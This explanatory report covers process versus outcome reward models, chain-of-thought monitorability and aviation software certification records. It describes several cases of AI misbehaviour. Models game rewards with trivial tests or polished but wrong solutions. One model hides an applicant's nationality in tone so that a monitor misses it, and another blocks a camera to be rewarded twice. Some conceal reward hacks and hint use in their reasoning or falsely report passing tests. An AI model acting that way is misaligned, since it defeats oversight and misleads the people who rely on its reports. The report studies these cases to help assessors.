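A test that checks only final answers cannot distinguish a model that reasons well from one that reaches the right answer by a wrong route. The same problem arises in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. If only the final answer is rewarded, training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Some developers therefore reward the steps too, and may report this as "process supervision". How useful that report is to an assessor depends on who or what judged the steps and what else the model could be rewarded for.

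### How the two kinds of reward model work

A reward model is usually a language model retrained to grade another model's solutions. To build an outcome reward model (ORM), a developer collects solutions to problems with known answers, labels each solution by whether its final answer is correct, and trains the ORM to predict that label. For a process reward model (PRM), people read each solution and mark the first step that contains a mistake. The PRM learns to predict after each step whether the reasoning so far is correct.

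*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer reached by incorrect reasoning. A model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, instead of πr². Both formulas happen to give 4π. The table shows a slightly longer version of this solution, with invented PRM scores.

| Step | ORM label | PRM label | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
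| 1. The diameter is 4, so r = 2. | Correct | Correct | 0.98 |
| 2. The area is 2πr = 2π × 2 = 4π. | Correct | Incorrect | 0.05 |
| 3. The answer is 4π. | Correct | None, since labeling stops at the first mistake | 0.90 |

To compare whole solutions, the developer needs one score for each. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Here that is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.04, so this solution would rank near the bottom. An ORM that had learned its labels perfectly would score it close to 1.

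Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and thirty give 0.55. Taking the lowest step score instead avoids this, but the choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' main test (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum).

Developers use reward models in two ways. In reranking, a model generates many solutions and the reward model is used to select one, which leaves the first model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward, and training adjusts the model to produce solutions that score higher. A reward model that works well for reranking can still fail in training, because training pushes the model toward whatever the reward model scores too highly.

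### The founding comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. The DeepMind study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and reasoning error (trace error in the paper), the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. To estimate reasoning error, people checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

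Some of the models first learned to imitate human-written solutions. The others had only five worked solutions in their prompt. Each system then generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
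| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
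| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer errors were similar whether the model learned from answers alone or from human-written steps. Learning from answers needed only one to four tokens of human input per question, instead of hundreds. Reasoning errors differed far more. The lowest rate was 12.4% for reinforcement learning on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

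However, the 12.4% came from a model that had not learned from human solutions. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a reasoning error of 3.7% when an ORM chose its answers. Imitating human steps counts as process supervision in this study, so the results suggest that step-level feedback somewhere in training reduces reasoning errors. They do not show that a later stage of outcome rewards undoes this benefit, since adding that stage moved the reasoning error under majority voting from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

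The measurements are also noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The 3.8% figure would be 0.5% or 7.1% under the same two rules.

Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though it was trained only on outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for the model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. A real ORM might therefore score the circle solution lower than its label implies. This would also explain why training against an ORM, instead of directly on final answers, cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

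They warn that the same may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so judging answers and judging steps usually give the same result. In other work, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. An assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and training an ORM on those ratings would not teach it to mark the manipulation as a mistake.

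### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They built their PRM from GPT-4 and trained it on about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. To make the best use of the labelers' time, they mainly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

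The generator, the model that writes the solutions, then produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The solution the PRM ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

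The ORM and PRM had trained on different solutions, so comparing them was not a fair test of the two kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. They trained three sets of reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The first set learned from labels on each step, the second only from whether a solution contained any wrong step, and the third only from whether the final answer was correct. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the labels for the first two sets.

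Reward models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, and those trained on final-answer labels did worst. The experiment separates two reasons for this. First, checking only the final answer rewards solutions that get there through faulty reasoning, like the one about the circle. This explains why final-answer labels did worse than whole-solution labels that caught such cases. Second, step labels did better than both because they also showed where the mistake was. On a hard problem, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more of them is wrong teaches a reward model little.

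The data may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer error rates with process and outcome supervision. A small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better only with more step labels.

Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their experiments support this only for choosing among solutions to math problems. They never trained the generator with reinforcement learning, so they did not test what a model learns when it is rewarded for high PRM scores. They also scored the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% counted as correct may include solutions with flawed reasoning.

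The PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each a different color. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a solution that gave 1/6 as the probability that the bags end up with the same contents, but the correct probability is 1/3. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, overlooking that Bob has two balls of the color he received.

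### Step labels that measure outcomes

Because paying people to label steps is expensive, many developers estimate the labels automatically. They take a solution up to a given step, have a model complete it many times, and count how often the completions reach the right answer. If 14 of 16 do, the step gets a score of 0.875 or the label "correct". This method is called Monte Carlo estimation, and Math-Shepherd is a well-known PRM that uses it.

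The result measures an outcome, even though it looks like a process label. After step 2 of the circle solution, almost every completion will end in 4π, so the wrong formula gets a nearly perfect score. Conversely, a correct step toward a difficult proof will score badly if the model completing the proof usually fails later on. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can lead to a correct answer without being correct.

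ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A process reward model (PRM) built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd's estimated labels scored 28.9 out of 100, while another built on the same model with Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5. Better ways of cleaning up the estimated labels can help, but a small Qwen3 model that Fan and colleagues trained with one of them scored only 61.7. The same model scored 63.8 without such training, when they just asked it to check the steps.

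TIPS uses outcome labels to train a judge that checks each reasoning step. The judge writes an analysis of a solution, labels every step, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Only this last prediction earns a reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench without being told which steps were wrong. The written analysis was essential. A version that gave only labels improved by less than one point, while one that also wrote the analysis improved by about 14.

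This result gives some support to the explanation for the surprisingly good ORM, and Fan and colleagues also work out when to expect it. In simplified form, their argument is that

information about the steps in the judge's analysis ≥ A − B − C

where A is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis, B is the uncertainty that its errors leave, and C is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if one knew which steps were correct. In mathematics C is small. For agents that search the web or use other tools it is larger, because an agent can fail by leaving something out without taking any step that is clearly wrong. On a benchmark of such tasks, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

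A can also be too small if the judge can guess the outcome from superficial features of the solution. Fan and colleagues suspect that one weaker model took this shortcut. Its predictions of the outcome improved quickly, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. A developer who tracked only how well it predicted outcomes would have missed the decline.

### Why developers reward outcomes, and what goes wrong

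Despite the early results for PRMs, many developers now train reasoning models mainly on outcomes. DeepSeek-R1, which Wang and colleagues count among the pioneers of this approach, learned through large-scale reinforcement learning with strict answer matching. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) explain in *VeriGate* that the reward can come from a program that checks the mathematical answer, so the developer does not have to train a reward model. A PRM is a learned model with its own biases, which a model in training can exploit.

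Outcome rewards also have weaknesses. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If every solution fails, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, all eight solutions in a group will fail about 66% of the time (0.95^8). Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and still got none on 39.9% after a full pass through the training data. When a solution succeeds, every part of it gets the same credit, including any mistakes.

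Models can often reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave 2,500 science and engineering problems to a range of models and had experts check the responses. In 16.98% of the responses, the answer was right but the derivation was flawed. Automated verifiers usually miss these flaws. On such cases in the benchmark, four specialized verifiers caught between 5% and 12%, and the best model compared, GPT-OSS-120B, caught 46%. These detection rates apply to difficult cases, because the benchmark includes only responses on which GPT-OSS-120B gave inconsistent verdicts over eight tries.

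Rewarding a model for its PRM score instead of its final answer can fail badly. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, and it solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% for the same model trained on outcomes. Its PRM scores rose quickly during training, but its share of correct answers hardly moved. The model had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions that looked like good reasoning. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The failure isn't inevitable, since with a 7-billion-parameter model there was almost no difference between the two methods (92.0% against 92.3%).

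Scoring the hacked model's solutions with a second PRM exposed the hacking. On a set of hard problems, the solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from the other. Solutions from Agrawal and colleagues' own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, and about the same small share of them were correct. A large drop under a second PRM suggests that the model has learned to produce whatever the first PRM scores highly.

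*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes how a fluent solution with a single mistake can earn a high score from a process reward model (PRM). Asked to maximize a fraction with four positive variables, the model assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The rest of the argument was orderly and used plausible inequalities, and the PRM scored it 0.736.

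PROGRS keeps the process reward model (PRM) but limits its influence. It subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in a group from each wrong solution's score. In this example the average was 0.643, so the fluent but wrong solution kept a bonus of only 0.093. Wrong solutions with better steps still score higher than other wrong solutions, but their adjusted scores average zero, so as a group they gain nothing from the PRM. With eight solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% on 500 MATH problems using outcome rewards alone and 74.9% using PROGRS. With the PRM but without the subtraction, it scored 67.8%, slightly below the result for outcome rewards alone.

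Other methods give step scores a secondary role. Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model (PRM) only when every solution in a group is wrong. Wang and colleagues require both a right answer and a derivation that a verifier accepts. Adding the verifier to answer checking raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 43.2% to 47.1%, but lowered its score on one of them, SuperGPQA, from 41.3% to 31.6%. The verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, misses many flawed derivations, so even an unreliable judge can improve training.

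All three methods depend on having an answer to check. Their gains also appear mainly in final answers, so it is unclear how much of the trained models' reasoning is sound.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Agents raise a further problem. An agent that writes software or handles loan applications can use one action to change how a later action gets judged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Their point is that rewarding each step does not prevent it under ordinary reinforcement learning, because the training also gives early actions credit for the rewards that follow:

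ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: maximize reward now + overseer's approval now

In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), an overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful an action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. The agent gains nothing from an action whose only benefit is to make a later reward easier to get. MONA puts into practice Ought's argument for supervising process.

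Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In each, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned a lower reward but did better on those tests.

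In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model never triggered the monitor, but it was more accurate than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten application. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote of "very little disposable income". Swapping the nationalities changed the ordinary model's decisions but not the MONA model's.

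The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still passed the information on through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

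The benefit disappears if the approval depends on results. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Estimated step labels like Math-Shepherd's rely on the same kind of completion, so Farquhar and colleagues rule them out as a source of approval.

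MONA reduces performance. An agent trained this way will not learn strategies that its overseer cannot understand, whether harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could find AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but later proved excellent. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. The negative alignment tax that Lightman and colleagues found for choosing among math solutions does not carry over to this setting.

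The method also does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The evidence comes from small experiments. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model it was a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve. A fourth setting, with agents bidding in auctions, offered no evidence either way because neither method produced stable collusion.

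### What an assessor can infer from "process supervision"

The phrase "training on reasoning steps" covers too many methods to be strong evidence by itself, so an assessor needs to know what the developer did. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a developer could truthfully apply the phrase to every model trained to imitate human solutions, and those models' reasoning error rates ranged from 3.4% to 12.1%. In the MONA experiments, the agents that cheated had received the same step-by-step rewards as those that did not.

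| What the developer did | What an assessor may infer |
|---|---|
| Used a PRM with human step labels to choose among answers | Users probably see fewer flawed solutions to problems like those in the PRM's training data, as long as the PRM stays in the product. The underlying model is no different. |
| Estimated the step labels from completions | The supervision is closer to outcome supervision, whatever its name. |
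| Rewarded the PRM's score alone | The model may have learned to look convincing, so its solutions need checking by a judge that had no part in the training. |
| Combined step scores with verified answers | Final answers have probably improved, and the reasoning may have too. |
| Rewarded each step but let later rewards influence earlier actions | The incentive for multi-step reward hacking remains. |
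| Rewarded only immediate results and an overseer's foresight | Training gave no incentive for multi-step hacks, though single-step hacks remain possible. |

Even the most favorable of these inferences is about the kind of task the developer trained on, so good supervision of algebra is little evidence of how a model will behave when it has access to a company's email. The inference is also about the steps the model writes down, which may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

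An assessor can often test the reasoning directly instead of relying on the training method. Uesato and colleagues' measure needs only a sample of correct answers and people who can judge the steps. If experts check 200 randomly chosen correct answers and find no flawed reasoning, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers below 1.5% with 95% confidence, provided the experts miss none. For decisions like those about loans, the assessor can change a fact that should not matter and see whether the result changes. This works even when the written reasoning looks innocent, as the ordinary model's loan summaries did to the monitor.

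## Reading a model's written reasoning as evidence

Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like ideal process evidence because the model writes it while working on the task, rather than afterwards for an assessor. It also concerns one particular answer, and anyone who knows the subject can usually follow it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI already uses it to detect reward hacking.

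A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if it reflects what produced the answer. A temperature sensor in a sterilizer is good evidence of the temperature because it responds to heat and technicians can calibrate it against another thermometer. A chain of thought, however, comes from the same model that the assessor wants to check. Much of the model's computation also happens in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and does not have to appear in the text.

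### Testing whether the text is faithful

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers therefore change something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

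Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from A to C, the hint probably caused the switch. Reasoning that argues for C without mentioning the hint leaves out that likely cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

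In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When models switched their answers after a hint, they admitted its influence at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

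The rate at which a model acknowledges hints depends on the hint, so an assessor should not treat it as a fixed property of the model. Across all 12 models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for hints about the user's opinion the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

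It also matters which text the assessor reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. An assessor would have found an acknowledgment in about a third of the cases by reading only the answers, and in almost nine in ten by reading the reasoning as well. Many products show users only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside assessor may have to ask the developer for the original.

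Long, detailed reasoning is no sign of faithfulness. In Anthropic's tests, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Evidence also suggests that whether a model will use a hint is often determined before it writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted hint use as accurately as a monitor that read the whole text.

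### What a penalty on the reasoning did

Some of the clearest figures on how training affects this evidence come from a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google analyzed the run for its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

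Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. The table shows the percentages applied to a hypothetical 1,000 initial hacks, assuming the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |

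On these assumptions, the number of hacks that the model didn't mention quadrupled, but the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop in hacking-related words must therefore have come from the model writing less about each hack it mentioned, rather than from it leaving more hacks unmentioned. Even at the end, a careful reader could have caught almost two-thirds of the hacks.

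The penalty did more to weaken clean reasoning as evidence of an honest solution. Suppose a model never writes about hacking when its solution is honest. At the start of training, reasoning that didn't mention hacking was about nine times as likely with an honest solution as with a hack (1 ÷ 0.112), but by the end it was only 2.7 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.364). An assessor who gave a solution an even chance of being honest should have raised that to 90% after reading clean reasoning at the start, but only to 73% at the end.

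Google compared this run with a similar one conducted after it had hidden the reasoning from view. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without any penalty on the reasoning. Two small runs also cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model.

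Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this danger in 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many of the leading AI companies and institutes, draws on that work. It says that models that exploit flaws in their rewards often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch misbehavior that a monitor of actions misses. It also says that training that directly shapes the reasoning might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.

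When training rewards a model's written reasoning for looking good, the reasoning loses value as evidence, because bad work can then come with the same reasoning as good work. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If a reward hack scores lower when the model admits to it in its reasoning, training makes hacks without an admission more likely. A process reward model can create the same kind of pressure, so using one may improve the reasoning while making it less reliable as evidence.

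Like Google, OpenAI accidentally rewarded or penalized the chain of thought (CoT) of several models during reinforcement learning (RL). In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organization Redwood Research, concluded that OpenAI's analysis removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A little pressure on the reasoning may therefore do little damage, though OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would reduce monitorability.

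Rewarding the reasoning can also help, depending on what the reward measures. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their output, without using a monitor or labels of good and bad behavior. A model could not raise this reward just by sounding harmless, because harmless-sounding text that could precede any answer reveals little about which answer will follow. They tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, an explanation made up to fit an answer already chosen can also be informative about that answer, so a high score would not prove that the reasoning is faithful.

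### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's tendency to reason in writing from its need to do so on hard tasks. They base their argument that hard tasks require written reasoning on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

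A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, a word or part of a word. Within that pass, a late layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one. To work on that result further, the model has to write a token and read it back when it produces the next. So any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. If an act of sabotage takes that much planning, some of the planning has to be in the text.

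Emmons and colleagues tested whether people could follow such reasoning. They had a model grade the reasoning of five other models on difficult problems those models had solved correctly. It graded legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer). Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. They left out easy problems, where the model may already have had the answer and written the text to justify it, and wrong answers, where a confused model may write confused reasoning.

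These scores are good evidence that 2025 models normally wrote down usable reasoning on hard tasks. They do not measure whether the models followed that reasoning. Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor. A model could also write down enough reasoning to solve the problem but leave out why it produced one solution rather than another.

Reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has penalized it. Young reports that when Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes, the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Google's run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten hacks before the penalty took effect. One possible explanation is that copying an answer takes no planning, whereas the hacks in Google's run did. An assessor should therefore ask how much reasoning the feared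 behavior would take. Reasoning that shows no sign of misbehavior is better evidence against a long, concealed cyberattack than against a single harmful click.

The argument from necessity also weakens as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict ordinary text better after pretraining can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor as they scale. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*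 (2026), draganover reaches a similar conclusion and wants every leading developer to publish how much its models can do without written reasoning.

Models' written reasoning is already becoming less useful as evidence of misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's release document for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. In March 2026, OpenAI had found it reassuring that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. Cheng notes that one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had much stronger control than others, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

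### What an assessor should check

An assessor who wants to rely on written reasoning should first find out whether training ever rewarded or penalized it. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A developer may directly penalize long or offensive reasoning, or reward valid steps. Training may also influence the reasoning indirectly if the people or models that grade the answers can see it. Even a grader that sees only the answers can affect the reasoning somewhat, because the model uses many of the same weights to write both. Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning across several runs if they repeatedly use a monitor to find reward hacks and then change the training to remove them.

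A company's statement that it does not train on reasoning is weak evidence, because the company can make it in good faith and be wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidental training on reasoning at another leading developer. It is better for the assessor to ask for samples of the exact text that each grader received at each stage of training. If the reasoning appears in the samples, the assessor should ask how long the error lasted, what the grader rewarded and whether the developer compared the affected model with one trained without the error.

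The next check is whether the model's statements match its actions. If a model writes that it ran the tests and they passed, the log should contain a test run with that result. *Why do models task game* found that models often misrepresent their work without any sign of planned deception in their reasoning. A typical passage before a false report was just "Let me summarize what I've done." A monitor looking for bad intentions would find nothing there, but comparing the report with the log would show that it was false.

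By comparing the two, an assessor can also estimate how often misbehavior is silent, provided that the assessor identifies the misbehavior from actions and results alone. Google could count silent hacks only because it could recognize hacks without relying on the model's admissions. Such estimates also require enough known cases. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that fewer than 5% of a model's hacks are silent takes about 60 independently identified hacks, all of them mentioned in the reasoning. If the developer knows of only five, the silent rate could still be as high as 45% even if the reasoning mentions all five.

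A good monitor must also avoid flagging everything. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores monitors by multiplying the share of misbehavior they flag by the share of acceptable behavior they don't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of misbehavior and doesn't flag 80% of acceptable runs scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores zero. Evaluators should measure both shares on tasks like those the model will do in use.

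Some harmful actions look innocent in the log, so comparing statements with actions will not expose them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In those cases, an assessor can intervene in the reasoning, as researchers do when they cut it short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the written reasoning contains, that reasoning probably had little effect on it, and the assessor should give the reasoning's innocent appearance little weight.

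## What development records reveal about later behavior

A development record covers the whole model, unlike the model's written reasoning, which concerns one answer at a time. Aviation engineers have kept similar records for their software since the 1980s, and specialists still disagree about how much those records reveal.

### What the software standards ask for

Makers of commercial airplanes usually get their software approved by following DO-178C, a standard from December 2011. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for about two decades (Holloway, *Making the Implicit Explicit*). Rushby (*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, 2011) describes the new edition as essentially a series of supplements to the old one, so most of what researchers know about DO-178B still applies to DO-178C.

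DO-178B sorts software by how bad a failure would be. A failure of Level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of Level E software would not affect the aircraft's operation. Rushby counts 66 objectives in the standard. Level A software must meet all of them, Level B 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. For some objectives, the checkers must be independent of the development team.

Much of the work is tracing requirements. Suppose an alarm must sound if the airplane is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers link this requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, the tests must also meet a demanding coverage standard called MC/DC by showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The alarm needs one test in which both conditions hold and it sounds, and two in which only one condition holds and it stays silent.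 A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

Engineers write these tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that this practice also exposes requirements that are too vague and code that no test based on them can reach.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, goes further and sets numerical targets for its four safety integrity levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), a Level 1 system that runs continuously may fail dangerously once every 100,000 to 1 million hours, and a Level 4 system once every 100 million to 1 billion hours. For software, the standard recommends more demanding techniques at higher levels. According to one of its annexes, supporting a Level 4 claim from experience alone would take 3 billion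 hours without a failure, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule. Nobody can wait that long for a new product, so most of the evidence for the claim has to come from the development record.

### From correct code to a low failure rate

Aviation's safety targets are failure rates, but the objectives in DO-178B are about correctness, and software at higher levels must meet more of them. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures.

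His answer uses an idea that Littlewood and others developed, that software may be "possibly perfect". A perfect program would never suffer a safety failure, however long people used it. Nobody can be sure that a given program is perfect, but an assessor can put a probability on it, and good development work should raise that probability. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

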